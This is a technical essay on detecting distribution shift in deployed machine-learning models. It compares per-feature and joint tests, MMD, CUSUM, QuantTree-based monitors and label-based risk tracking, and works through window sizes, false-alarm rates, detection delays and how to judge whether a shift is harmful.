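In October 2026, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol and Istanbul Technical University repeated part of the Failing Loudly experiment in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. They ran separate tests on raw pixels, separate tests on 32 random projections, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the originals by three to five percentage points on average.

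The random projections were poor at detecting Gaussian noise. When the noise affected every image, separate tests on raw pixels typically detected it with 50 images, while tests on the projections typically missed it with 1,000 and detected it with 10,000. With 1,000 images, MMD detected the removal of a class 60% of the time on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 27% and 13% for the other tests.

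Pullu and colleagues compared per-feature and joint tests on simulated data streams with 2 to 9 dimensions. In these streams, the relation between the features and a class label changed while the distribution of the features did not. The tests received the label as an extra column. In two of the five families of streams, separate tests on each column detected none of the changes, while MMD and tests on projections detected all of them. A projection combines columns, so a change in how two columns depend on each other can alter the distribution of the projected values. Random projections can therefore reveal changes that separate tests of the original columns miss, if the dimension is low enough for the change to remain detectable after projection.

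Their largest experiment used a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system, reduced to 11 columns. They left the features unchanged and altered an artificial label in one of those columns. Each recent window had about 2.75 million rows. The version of MMD that handled this volume replaces the kernel with 200 random cosine functions, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of rows rather than the square of that number.

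| Test | Changed windows detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fast MMD, 5.2% to 10.3% of labels altered | 80.4% | 3.2% |
| Average distance along random projections, same changes | 82.7% | about 10% |
| Fast MMD, 0.29% to 0.57% of labels altered | 0% | about 3% |
| Separate test on each column, all changes | 100% | 100% |
| Exact MMD on 3,000 rows, all changes | 100% | 98.4% |

The separate tests failed because two identifier columns differed between the reference sample and every recent window, whether or not the labels had changed. Pullu and colleagues present this as a weakness of per-feature monitoring, but the exact version of MMD, which is a joint test, also raised almost constant false alarms. The table therefore reflects how they sampled the data and set the thresholds more than the merits of joint tests. The share of positive labels also changed, by up to about six percentage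 points. A test on the labels alone could have detected a change of that size with about 640 rows per window. All the results come from a single run of each scenario.

An older and broader comparison, *Combining Univariate Approaches for Ensemble Change Detection in Multivariate Data* (Faithfull, Rodríguez and Kuncheva, 2018), favoured separate tests. It assigned one detector to each feature and combined their alarms. Over 96 datasets, these combinations consistently outperformed three joint detectors. All three joint detectors were likelihood-based, so the result does not show that per-feature tests also beat MMD.

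### Aerial photographs and text embeddings

Almansour and Tonguz tested small windows on classifier embeddings in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026). They trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. ResNet-18, whose standard version has 512 embedding coordinates, fell from 98% to 84% accuracy on one of the new collections.

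Detection generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 32 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the differences between two distributions over their whole range, had a consistently high detection rate on that collection even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance did poorly with small windows. The detection rate counts only shifted windows, so a test that raised frequent false alarms would also score well.

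Almansour and Tonguz also scored images one at a time with six methods, which separated old images from new ones with AUCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. Averaging weak scores like these over several images can produce a good monitor. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread for old and new images, and the reference average is known, averaging 16 scores from a method with an AUC of 0.71 would detect the shift about 94% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate.

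Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, examined text embeddings with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions in windows of 200 documents. The 384-dimensional embeddings had an estimated intrinsic dimension of about eight, yet it took 160 principal components to account for 90% of their variance. The embeddings apparently lie near a surface that curves through many directions, so eight principal components cannot describe it fully.

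Kaleche made the documents in a window less diverse, then transformed their embeddings to restore the original mean and covariance. Monitoring the covariance gave an AUC between 0.54 and 0.66. Monitoring kurtosis, here the average fourth power of the distance from the mean after whitening, gave an AUC of 1.00 at all three dimensions. Kurtosis also detected every changed window at a 1% false-alarm rate when the embeddings were reduced to nine principal components.

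MMD had an AUC of 0.60 with the median bandwidth and 1.00 with a quarter of that bandwidth or less. The mean did not change, and the difference was on a finer scale than the median bandwidth. With a bandwidth matched to that scale, MMD also detected every changed window at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Kaleche optimised a change to evade the monitors of covariance, nearest-neighbour distances and kurtosis, their AUCs fell to 0.61–0.64, while the matched MMD's AUC stayed at 1.00.

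The number of components mattered too. One statistic based on loops in the cloud of embeddings had an AUC of 0.51 with five components, 0.72 with nine and 1.00 with 30. The changes were artificial, so the detection rates do not predict how well the same tests would detect a gradual change in what users write about.

### Monitor more than one representation

An operator can detect more kinds of change by testing two representations that miss different ones. The classifier's outputs respond to changes that affect its predictions, and a few low-variance components can reveal a faulty sensor that the classifier ignores. As with the whitened and unwhitened tests, each test can use half of the allowed false-alarm rate. For a mean shift of one standard deviation in ten dimensions, halving the rate raises the required window from 33 observations to about 38.

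The operator also has to account for any choice made by looking at the recent window. A monitor that keeps whichever of 100 components differs most in that window needs a higher threshold, just as the largest-coordinate test does. As Song explains, a permutation test remains valid if the program repeats the whole selection in every shuffle. Or the operator can choose the components using separate data and then keep them fixed.

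## Set the window, the threshold and the acceptable delay

The window sizes in the previous sections are for a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate. A monitor repeats its test for as long as the model is in use, so even a low rate eventually produces false alarms. The operator has to decide how often false alarms may occur and how long a real change may go unnoticed, because reducing one increases the other.

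### Why an hourly 5% test fails

A monitor that tests a new window every hour at a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm every 20 hours on average, or about 438 times a year. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 71%. Staff who investigate these alarms will soon start ignoring them.

The usual measure of false alarms in continuous monitoring is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. *Nonparametric and Online Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams using QuantTree* (Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi, 2022) shows that testing separate windows of n observations with false-alarm probability α gives an ARL of n/α. With 1,000 observations per window and α = 5%, the ARL is 20,000 observations.

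To average one false alarm a year, an hourly test needs α = 1/8,760, or about 0.01%, which gives 438 times fewer false alarms than α = 5%. If the statistic is Gaussian, the threshold rises from 1.645 to 3.69 standard deviations, and the window needed for 80% power grows by a factor of 3.3.

The ARL is only an average. If the false-alarm probability is the same at every test, a monitor with an ARL of one year has a 63% chance of a false alarm within the first year. To have a 95% chance of no false alarms in that year, the monitor needs an ARL of about 20 years.

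Many monitors test after every observation, using a sliding window of the latest n, to avoid waiting for a new window to fill. Successive windows then share all but one observation, so their test results are nearly identical. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, point out that an operator who ignores this overlap can get an average run length orders of magnitude longer than intended. The monitor is then needlessly slow to detect real changes.

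They set the threshold by simulation instead:

1. Remove 2n − 1 random observations from the reference sample and treat them as a stream of new data.
2. Slide the window along this stream, and compare each position with the rest of the reference sample.
3. Repeat this many times. At each position, set the threshold so that a share α of the simulated streams that have not yet raised an alarm do so.

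The thresholds vary over the first n tests and then stay constant. Without the removal in step 1, observations could appear in both samples, which would make the samples look too similar and the threshold too low. The method works with any statistic, including MMD, but it assumes independent observations and a large reference sample.

### CUSUM and the shortest possible delay

The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A fixed window works poorly when the size of the change is unknown, since a large change could trigger an alarm before the window fills and a small one needs a longer window. The CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, doesn't need a preset window because it accumulates evidence for as long as that evidence favours a change.

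Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory. If the operator knows the distributions before and after the change, CUSUM updates one number, W, after each observation:

new W = max(0, old W + log-likelihood ratio of the observation).

It raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. Before a change, the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average, so W keeps returning to zero. After a change, W rises by an average of I per observation, where I is the KL divergence averaged over new observations.

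The ARL is at least e^b, so setting b to the natural logarithm of the desired ARL is enough to achieve it. The average delay is then roughly log(ARL)/I. For an ARL of one million, b is 13.8. A mean shift of one standard deviation has I = 0.5, so the delay is about 28 observations in any number of dimensions. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five observations to this delay.

### What an unknown change adds to the delay

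An operator rarely knows the new distribution. Suppose the change can alter K parameters, such as the means of K coordinates, by unknown amounts. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound for this case. For any monitor, the largest value of delay × I over all the possible changes is at least

log(ARL) + (K/2) log log(ARL) + a constant.

With an ARL of one million and the constant left out, this is 13.8 + 1.3 = 15.1 for K = 1 and 13.8 + 131.3 = 145.1 for K = 100. For changes with I = 0.5, the delays are about 30 and 290 observations.

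The second figure is unreliable. The bound holds as the ARL grows with K fixed, and it omits a constant that can depend on K. It also applies to the change that a given monitor is worst at detecting, which may not be the one the operator cares about. For a mean shift of one standard deviation in 100 dimensions, the squared-distance test with a known reference mean has 80% power with separate windows of about 82 observations and an ARL of one million. Its average delay is at most about 150 observations, half the formula's figure. The formula also grows in proportion to K, whereas this test's window grows only as √d.

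Knowing roughly how many coordinates will change shortens the delay. *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (2020) proves a shorter delay bound for a monitor that ignores coordinates with weak evidence of change, when far fewer than √d coordinates change. Halme and Koivunen compared six monitors on 100 coordinates with I = 0.5 and an ARL of about 1,000. Methods designed for sparse changes were fastest when one coordinate changed. A method that estimates all the means together and shrinks the estimates towards a common value became more competitive as more coordinates changed.

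*A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) includes a simulation with 1,000 coordinates, and the results suggest that one monitor can handle both cases. Two older detectors, one by Xie and Siegmund and one by Chan, were among the fastest whether 1, 10, 100 or all 1,000 coordinates changed. The comparison did not include the shrinkage method.

### When dimension grows with the window

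Some monitors estimate the new distribution from the latest n observations and use the estimate in the CUSUM formula. Malinas, Song and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection*, analyse this approach for Gaussian data when d grows in proportion to n. They find that the delay is approximately

log(ARL) / (I − E),

where E is the KL divergence between the true new distribution and the estimated one. Estimation error therefore cancels part of the evidence for a change. If E is larger than I, the statistic tends to fall after the change, and the monitor may take as long to raise an alarm as it would with no change at all.

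E can be very large when the monitor estimates a whole covariance matrix. With d = 100, n = 200 and equal true variances, the sample covariance gives E ≈ 35, while a mean shift of one standard deviation has I = 0.5. E falls below 0.5 only when the window holds more than 5,000 observations. If the monitor estimates only the mean, E is about d/(2n), which falls below 0.5 once n exceeds 100. These figures only illustrate the formula, because the theory assumes that I grows in proportion to d.

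A bad estimate does not cause extra false alarms, because the monitor computes it from earlier observations only and the guarantee that the ARL is at least e^b still holds. Malinas and colleagues recommend a shrinkage estimator, which corrects the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. They prove that, in their setting, it gives the shortest delay of any estimator that adjusts only those eigenvalues. Unlike the ordinary method, it also works when d exceeds n.

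### Testing 768 features at once

An operator who tests each of 768 embedding coordinates separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, gets about 38 false alarms per check. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed rate by the number of tests, so each coordinate gets a rate of 0.05/768, or 0.0065%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at a check to at most 5%.

With the correction, the required window grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of coordinates, d. For a two-sided test, the correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.99 standard deviations, which triples the window needed for 80% power against a shift in one coordinate. With 768,000 coordinates, the threshold is 5.40 and the window is five times that of a single test.

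The same approach covers repeated checks. Testing 768 coordinates every hour makes 6.7 million comparisons a year. Keeping false alarms to one a year requires a threshold of about 5.25 and a window 4.7 times as large as that of a single 5% test on one coordinate.

A Bonferroni correction sets the threshold higher than necessary when coordinates are strongly correlated, because their false alarms tend to coincide. *Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series* (Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates Gaussian data with the reference sample's covariance and takes the threshold from the largest simulated difference. At each step, its monitor compares the reference mean with the averages of the latest one, two, three and more observations, so it needs no fixed window length.

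The tests of this monitor used only 100 reference observations and between 100 and 1,600 coordinates. In the Gaussian runs with the recommended settings, the false-alarm rate over 100 new observations was 2.3% to 3.8%, below the intended 5%. Higher dimension still reduced power. When one coordinate shifted by 0.8 standard deviations halfway through the new observations, the monitor detected the change in 49% of runs at d = 100 and 41% at d = 200.

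Per-feature tests can still miss changes in correlation, as the earlier comparisons showed. The operator could also test the correlation of every pair of coordinates. With 768 coordinates there are 294,528 pairs, but the corrected threshold for that many tests is only 5.23, so the window must be about 1.6 times as large as for 768 tests. The main drawbacks are more computation and greater sensitivity to heavy tails.

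If each alarm leads to a separate repair, such as replacing one sensor, a few false alarms among many correct ones may be acceptable. For this case, Halme and Koivunen describe monitors that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

### QuantTree: a false-alarm rate that does not depend on dimension

Thresholds from a formula are only as good as the assumed distribution. QuantTree, a method for dividing data into bins, removes this assumption. With 4,096 reference observations and 32 bins, it works as follows:

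1. Pick a coordinate at random and cut it at a value that separates the 128 most extreme reference observations on one side from the rest. The region beyond the cut is the first bin.
2. Set those 128 observations aside, pick another coordinate at random, and cut off 128 of the remaining observations in the same way.
3. Continue until 128 observations are left. They define the last bin.

If nothing has changed, about 1/32 of new observations fall in each bin. The operator counts the recent observations in each bin, squares the difference from the expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results across bins.

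The false-alarm rate does not depend on the data's distribution because the cuts use only ranks. When nothing has changed, a new observation is equally likely to take any rank among the reference observations, whatever the coordinate measures. Each cut uses one coordinate, so the number of other coordinates makes no difference. Frittoli and colleagues prove that the true bin probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of probabilities that add up to one. This distribution depends only on the size of the reference sample and the chosen share for each bin. Ranks require distinct values, so Frittoli and colleagues added imperceptible noise to datasets with many repeated values.

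QT-EWMA turns QuantTree into a continuous monitor. It tracks the share of observations in each bin with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives recent observations more weight than old ones, and compares these shares with the expected ones after every observation. Frittoli and colleagues simulated a million streams of bin numbers to set the thresholds. Neither d nor the data's distribution enters the simulation, so the same thresholds apply to any continuous data.

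In the experiments, the measured ARL stayed close to the target for Gaussian data with 16 and 64 dimensions and for real datasets. Scan-B, an MMD-based monitor, missed the target by a lot when the target ARL was long, because its threshold comes from an approximation.

Dimension still affected the delay. *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams Controlling False Alarms*, an earlier paper on the method by Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi, compared monitors on Gaussian data with an sKL of 2. At d = 4, every monitor had an average delay below 100 observations, and QT-EWMA had the shortest. At d = 32, the longest average delays exceeded 1,000 observations. A log-likelihood monitor did best there, unsurprisingly, since it assumed Gaussian data. Scan-B had shorter delays than QT-EWMA at d = 32, but QT-EWMA was faster on average across seven real datasets with 5 to 50 dimensions.

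QT-EWMA cannot detect a change that only moves observations within their bins. This limitation becomes severe in high dimensions. Making 32 bins requires only 31 cuts, so at least 737 of 768 coordinates have no cut. A fault confined to one of those coordinates has no effect on the statistic if that coordinate is independent of the others. Frittoli and colleagues acknowledge that such histograms may not suit raw images or signals and recommend extracting features first.

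### A traffic budget for a small share of requests

Drift often begins in a small share of traffic, for example when one customer starts using a service in a new way. Suppose a team monitors 768-dimensional embeddings whose coordinates are independent with equal variance, and 1% of requests shift by Δ = 1. The mean of all requests then moves by only 0.01 standard deviations.

The table gives the number of requests needed per window for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, calculated with the formulas from earlier sections. The average log-likelihood does especially badly because it falls by only 0.005, while the log-likelihoods of individual requests have a standard deviation of about 20.

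| Test | 1% of requests shift by Δ = 1 | 1% of requests shift by Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 190 million | 300,000 |
| Squared distance between window means | 2.1 million | 82,000 |
| Projection onto the known direction | 120,000 | 5,000 |

The next table shows how long three hypothetical services would take to collect these windows. The first could be a hospital department, the second a business tool and the third a large consumer service.

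| Test and shift | 1,000 requests a day | 100,000 a day | 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, Δ = 1 | 520 years | 5 years | 2 days |
| Window means, Δ = 1 | 5.6 years | 3 weeks | 30 minutes |
| Known direction, Δ = 1 | 4 months | 30 hours | 2 minutes |
| Log-likelihood, Δ = 5 | 10 months | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| Window means, Δ = 5 | 12 weeks | 20 hours | 1 minute |
| Known direction, Δ = 5 | 5 days | 1 hour | 4 seconds |

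The hospital department cannot detect the smaller shift soon enough to be useful with any of these tests. The business tool can detect it in three weeks from window means, but would need years with the log-likelihood. The consumer service collects enough data for every test, so its main problem is false alarms.

A 5% test on three-week windows gives the business tool about one false alarm a year. The same test on 30-minute windows would give the consumer service nearly 900. To have only one a year, the consumer service needs windows of about four million requests, which take roughly an hour to collect.

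Smaller services can often gain more by dividing their traffic than by choosing a better statistic. In all three tests, the required window scales inversely with the square of the share of requests that shift. If a service has 100 equally active customers and the shifted 1% of requests all come from one of them, then all of that customer's requests have shifted. Monitoring each customer separately, with a Bonferroni correction across the 100, the squared-distance test needs about 350 requests from that customer to detect the change. These arrive within about 35,000 requests overall, so the service detects the change roughly 60 times sooner than it would by pooling all its traffic.

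Averages are also inefficient when a few requests move a long way in a known direction. With Δ = 5, the operator could count the requests that lie more than three standard deviations from the reference mean in that direction. Their share rises from 0.14% to about 1.1% after the change. If the normal rate is known from a long reference period, counting them needs about 400 requests for 80% power, while averaging the projections needs about 2,600.

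### Requests that depend on each other

The budget assumes that requests are independent, but one user may send 20 similar requests in a row. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.05 in each coordinate, the variance of the window mean is 1.95 times what it would be for independent requests. A window of 20,000 requests from 1,000 such users then contains about as much information as 10,000 independent ones.

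As in the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates, the extra variance also causes false alarms in the squared-distance test. Dependence that raises the variance of the window means by 10% adds few false alarms at d = 10 but causes them in most windows at d = 768. A larger window does not help, because the statistic's average rises by the same percentage whatever the window size.

If users are independent of each other, the operator can average each user's requests and run a permutation test that shuffles users instead of requests. In the example above, this preserves nearly all the information, whereas keeping one request per user would leave only 1,000 observations. The operator also has to allow for daily and weekly cycles, for instance by comparing Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings.

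The theory for dependent data is less complete. Frittoli and colleagues assume independent observations and suggest preprocessing time series so that this assumption holds. Bastian and colleagues study a related method for finding changes in past data and prove that its Gaussian approximation still holds when dependence fades quickly over time. To use that approximation, the operator must estimate a covariance that includes correlations between successive observations, which is difficult in practice.

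### A reference sample that is too small

A small reference sample limits what a monitor can detect, however much new data arrives, because the uncertainty in the reference mean remains in every comparison. With 768 coordinates, the squared-distance test needs about one million reference requests to have 80% power against the 1% shift with Δ = 1, even if the recent window is infinitely large. For Δ = 5, it needs about 41,000.

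Setting the threshold from past data also takes a long record. An operator who tests hourly and wants about one false alarm a year needs a threshold that only about one in 8,760 stable windows exceeds, but a month of stable data contains only about 720 separate windows. In experiments by Frittoli and colleagues, a log-likelihood monitor raised false alarms more often than intended even with 4,096 reference observations, because it had to estimate its threshold by resampling part of them.

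QT-EWMA kept its ARL near the target with as few as 64 reference observations, because its thresholds account for the sample size. With so few observations, though, it takes longer to detect a change, because real changes are hard to distinguish from errors in the bin probabilities. When 64 observations are split into 32 bins, each bin contains two, and the standard deviation of its true probability is about 69% of the average, compared with 9% for 4,096 observations.

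Frittoli and colleagues therefore tested a version that updates the bin probabilities with new observations until it raises an alarm. It shortened delays considerably with 64 or 128 reference observations but made little difference with 256. However, the monitor may start to treat changed data as normal before it detects the change. Stopping the updates after a total of 512 or 1,024 observations reduced this risk and shortened the delays further.

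## Decide whether a detected shift matters

Although a monitor misses changes when it has little data, with a great deal of data it detects changes that make no difference to the model. For example, with 768 independent coordinates of equal variance and 100 million requests per window, the squared-distance test has 80% power against a mean shift of only 0.0014 standard deviations. An alarm would be correct, because the distributions differ, but few operators would want to act on it.

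### Two clear shifts that left accuracy intact

*Failing Loudly* compared MNIST's own training and test images, which should not differ, and found a shift. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the sixes gave a p-value (the probability of so large a difference if nothing had changed) of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ after correction for 784 pixels. A classifier trained on MNIST nevertheless handles both kinds of six, and Rabanser and colleagues' check for harm classified the shift as harmless.

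Their other case used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. The reference images showed the objects at angles from 0 to 175 degrees, and the new images showed them at the remaining angles. The tests detected this shift too, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

Rabanser and colleagues checked for harm by reusing the domain classifier from their shift tests. They labelled only the images it most confidently marked as new, and measured the original model's accuracy on those. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. However, if only some of the inputs have changed, accuracy on the most unusual ones can overstate the overall damage.

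### Test for a change larger than a tolerance

An operator can also build a tolerance into the test. Quanz and Dette (2025), in *Practically Significant Change Points in High Dimension*, argue that when an observation has many coordinates, it is implausible that all their means stay exactly the same. They therefore test whether the size of the shift exceeds a threshold, instead of whether it differs from zero.

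A simplified version uses two windows of n independent observations and the squared distance between their means, corrected so that its average equals Δ², the squared length of the true shift. If the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, the variance of this estimate is

8Δ²/n + 8d/n².

The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds the squared tolerance by more than 1.645 standard deviations. The first term of the variance does not depend on dimension, and it dominates once n is much larger than d/Δ². Suppose the operator tolerates shifts of up to 0.1 standard deviations and wants 80% power against a shift of 0.12. Most of the data is needed to distinguish these two shifts, and raising d from 1 to 768 only about doubles the observations required per window, from about 29,000 to 61,000.

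Quanz and Dette's test also allows successive observations to be correlated and the time of change to be unknown. They avoid estimating a large covariance matrix by dividing the statistic by a measure of how much it varies as the sample grows, which cancels the unknown variance. The test examines a completed sequence, so it suits periodic review better than continuous monitoring.

Whether a shift counts as a change depends on how the operator measures its size. Quanz and Dette's first measure divides the squared length of the shift by the number of coordinates. If one of 768 coordinates moves by a full standard deviation, the result is 0.0013, the same as if all of them moved by 0.036 standard deviations. A broken sensor that affects only one coordinate could therefore easily fall within the tolerance. Their second measure divides by the number of coordinates that changed, which gives 1 for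 the broken sensor, but the test must then estimate which coordinates changed.

Quanz and Dette suggest that operators who cannot specify a tolerance try a range of values or compute a confidence interval for the squared size of the shift. Neither method shows how large a shift the model can withstand, because that also depends on the shift's direction.

### Changes that a model ignores

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the direction of a shift matters. It studies two chest X-ray classifiers that turn each image into a 1,024-dimensional embedding and compute outputs from it with a single linear layer. For any five of those outputs, the embedding has 1,019 independent directions along which a shift leaves all five unchanged.

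In one experiment, researchers moved the embeddings along directions that left all 18 of the model's outputs unchanged. A monitor that applied MMD to 64 principal components of the embedding raised an alarm in all six trials, while the same test on five outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images themselves, such as by blur, noise or rotation, the embedding monitor detected 97% of cases and the output monitor 52%.

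The embedding monitor had a higher detection rate, but it was not a better guide to harm as Badea and colleagues mainly measured it, by the rise in the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The change in the average predicted probability estimated the rise with less than half the error of a baseline that always guessed the average rise from other kinds of alteration, while the embedding signals did no better than the baseline. But for losses in AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, MMD on the embedding gave the best estimates.

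Both classifiers performed poorly even on unaltered images, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. Two better models with different designs gave the same result for changes that did not affect the outputs. With those models, the embedding monitor also missed all six deliberate shifts in the outputs, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones.

### Monitor the error rate directly

If correct answers are available, the operator can monitor the model's mistakes. Each case contributes one number, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. If the error rate is e, the average over n independent cases has variance e(1 − e)/n. This variance does not depend on the input's dimension, so for the same e and n, the sampling error is the same for a ten-column table and a million-pixel image.

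Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 7%. If the operator knows the old rate precisely, detecting the rise with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate takes

n = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.07 × 0.93))² / 0.02² ≈ 820

labelled cases. If the operator has to estimate the old rate from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 1,740. A rise to 6% takes about 3,100 cases with a known old rate, and a rise to 10% only about 150.

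A tolerance is easy to state here because it is in units the operator cares about, but it increases the number of labelled cases needed. If the operator accepts error rates up to 6%, showing that a true rate of 7% exceeds this limit takes about 3,700 labelled cases, compared with 820 without a tolerance.

Dolin and colleagues argue for tests of this kind in digital health. Hospitals often check models by hand and at irregular intervals, so a model's decline may harm patients before anyone notices it. Because a formal test has stated error rates and produces a reproducible record, they think it suits regulation better than a model that continually updates itself. They propose one test for whether performance has fallen from its original level by more than a set tolerance, and another for whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum.

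One proposed procedure first tests for a change in the data and tests performance only if it finds one. This saves labels, but if the first test misses a harmful change, the performance test never runs. The first test may be weak in high dimensions, so I would also run a small performance check on a fixed schedule.

### Labels are late, scarce and sometimes biased

A radiology department may process 1,000 images a day but have time to check only 20. It would then need 41 days to collect 820 labels. If the correct diagnosis takes another month to emerge, the alarm comes more than two months after the change.

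The labelled cases may also stop representing the patients. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that keeps checking the same mix of men and women after its patient population changes. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for men and 15% for women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month, which gives a measured rate of 6%. If women become 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 14%, but checking 90 men and 10 women still gives 6%.

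Automatic labels can drift as well. Many hospitals' X-ray labels come from software that reads radiologists' notes. Kore and colleagues cite evidence that notes about obese patients are more negative in tone, so the labels could become less accurate if a hospital sees more of these patients.

### Track the risk over time

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turn error monitoring into a continuous procedure. They call a shift harmful if it raises the model's risk, meaning its average loss, by more than a chosen tolerance, and benign otherwise. The loss can be the error rate or another bounded measure. The monitor works as follows:

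1. Use labelled cases from before release to compute an upper confidence bound on the original risk.
2. As new labels arrive, compute a lower confidence bound on the average risk since release. This bound has to hold at every moment simultaneously, so that the operator can check it as often as desired.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the average risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most the chosen level, such as 5%. This guarantee requires independent cases and a bounded loss, but no assumption about how the data change. The test also needs true labels for some cases, which may arrive late, and it measures risk only on those cases. If doctors label only the difficult cases, the result will not describe the rest.

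In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas applied three distortions to MNIST digits and tested for a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Only one, moving the digit within the image, was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a person. In another experiment, they added fog to CIFAR-10 photographs. For each image, the model gave a list of possible labels designed to omit the correct one at most 10% of the time. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised the omission rate by more than five percentage points.

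An average taken since release responds slowly to a late change. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for 10,000 cases and 15% afterwards, and the tolerance is an increase of five points. The average passes 10% only after another 10,000 cases. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes an average run length of at least 1/δ, where δ is each test's false-alarm probability. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes another method, whose expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

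*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor a model with fewer true labels. A second model, such as a language model, guesses the label of every case. The monitor averages the losses computed from these guesses, then adds the average of true loss minus guessed loss on the cases with true labels. This correction removes the bias no matter how poor the guesses are, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

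Accurate guessed labels reduce the noise in the estimated error rate. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, and the guessed labels correctly indicate whether the model erred in 98% of cases, with false alarms and missed errors equally common. The variance per labelled case then falls from 0.0475 to 0.02. If unlabelled cases are plentiful, the operator needs fewer than half as many true labels for the same precision.

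### Estimate harm without labels

When no recent labels exist, an operator can look for disagreement between models. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a test called the Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on its training data but disagree with it on the recent inputs. This should be hard if the training data determine the right answers for those inputs, so if it is easy, the deployed model's answers there depend on arbitrary features of its training.

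The Detectron trains classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the original data and disagree with it on recent inputs. One extra agreement on the original data counts for more than disagreeing on every recent input. The Detectron then repeats the training with unseen inputs from the reference period in place of the recent ones, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the recent inputs is unusually high by comparison. A second version compares how uncertain the combined classifiers are on the two sets of inputs.

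The table shows how often the second version detected a shift at a 5% false-alarm rate, alongside the best detection rate among seven alternatives at each sample size. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the heart-disease data are tables of patient measurements.

| Data | Detectron, 10 inputs | Best alternative, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Best alternative, 50 inputs |
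|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

These are small samples for such high-dimensional data. However, accuracy fell on all three datasets, so the experiment does not show whether the Detectron ignores harmless shifts. The supporting theorem covers a simpler version of the Detectron and proves only that enough disagreement implies some change in the inputs.

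The Detectron assumes covariate shift. Like other tests that use only inputs, it cannot detect pure concept drift. Ginsberg and colleagues add that it may miss harmful shifts if the deployed model comes from too limited a class of models, because the new classifiers share that limitation.

Other methods estimate the error rate from the model's confidence or from a separate model of its errors. Zhang, Cai and their co-authors point out that, to guarantee a false-alarm rate, these methods need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration (whether its stated probabilities match how often it is right), and that those assumptions are hard to check. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises some error estimators for assuming that errors must rise on new data, which causes false alarms when a shift is harmless.

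### Searching for a failing subgroup brings dimension back

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for some groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. The two-point difference could come entirely from a tenth of patients, for whom accuracy fell from 85% to 65%.

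Monitoring that group separately would take fewer labels than monitoring the average. If the old accuracy is known, detecting the overall fall takes about 2,000 labelled patients, while detecting the fall within the group takes only about 24 from that group, or 240 overall.

The operator rarely knows which group to watch. If the records contain 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 760 groups of patients defined by two of them, such as women with diabetes. With a Bonferroni correction for 760 tests, detecting the same fall takes about 80 patients from the affected group, or 800 overall. This is more than three times as many labels as when the group is known in advance, but still fewer than when monitoring only the average.

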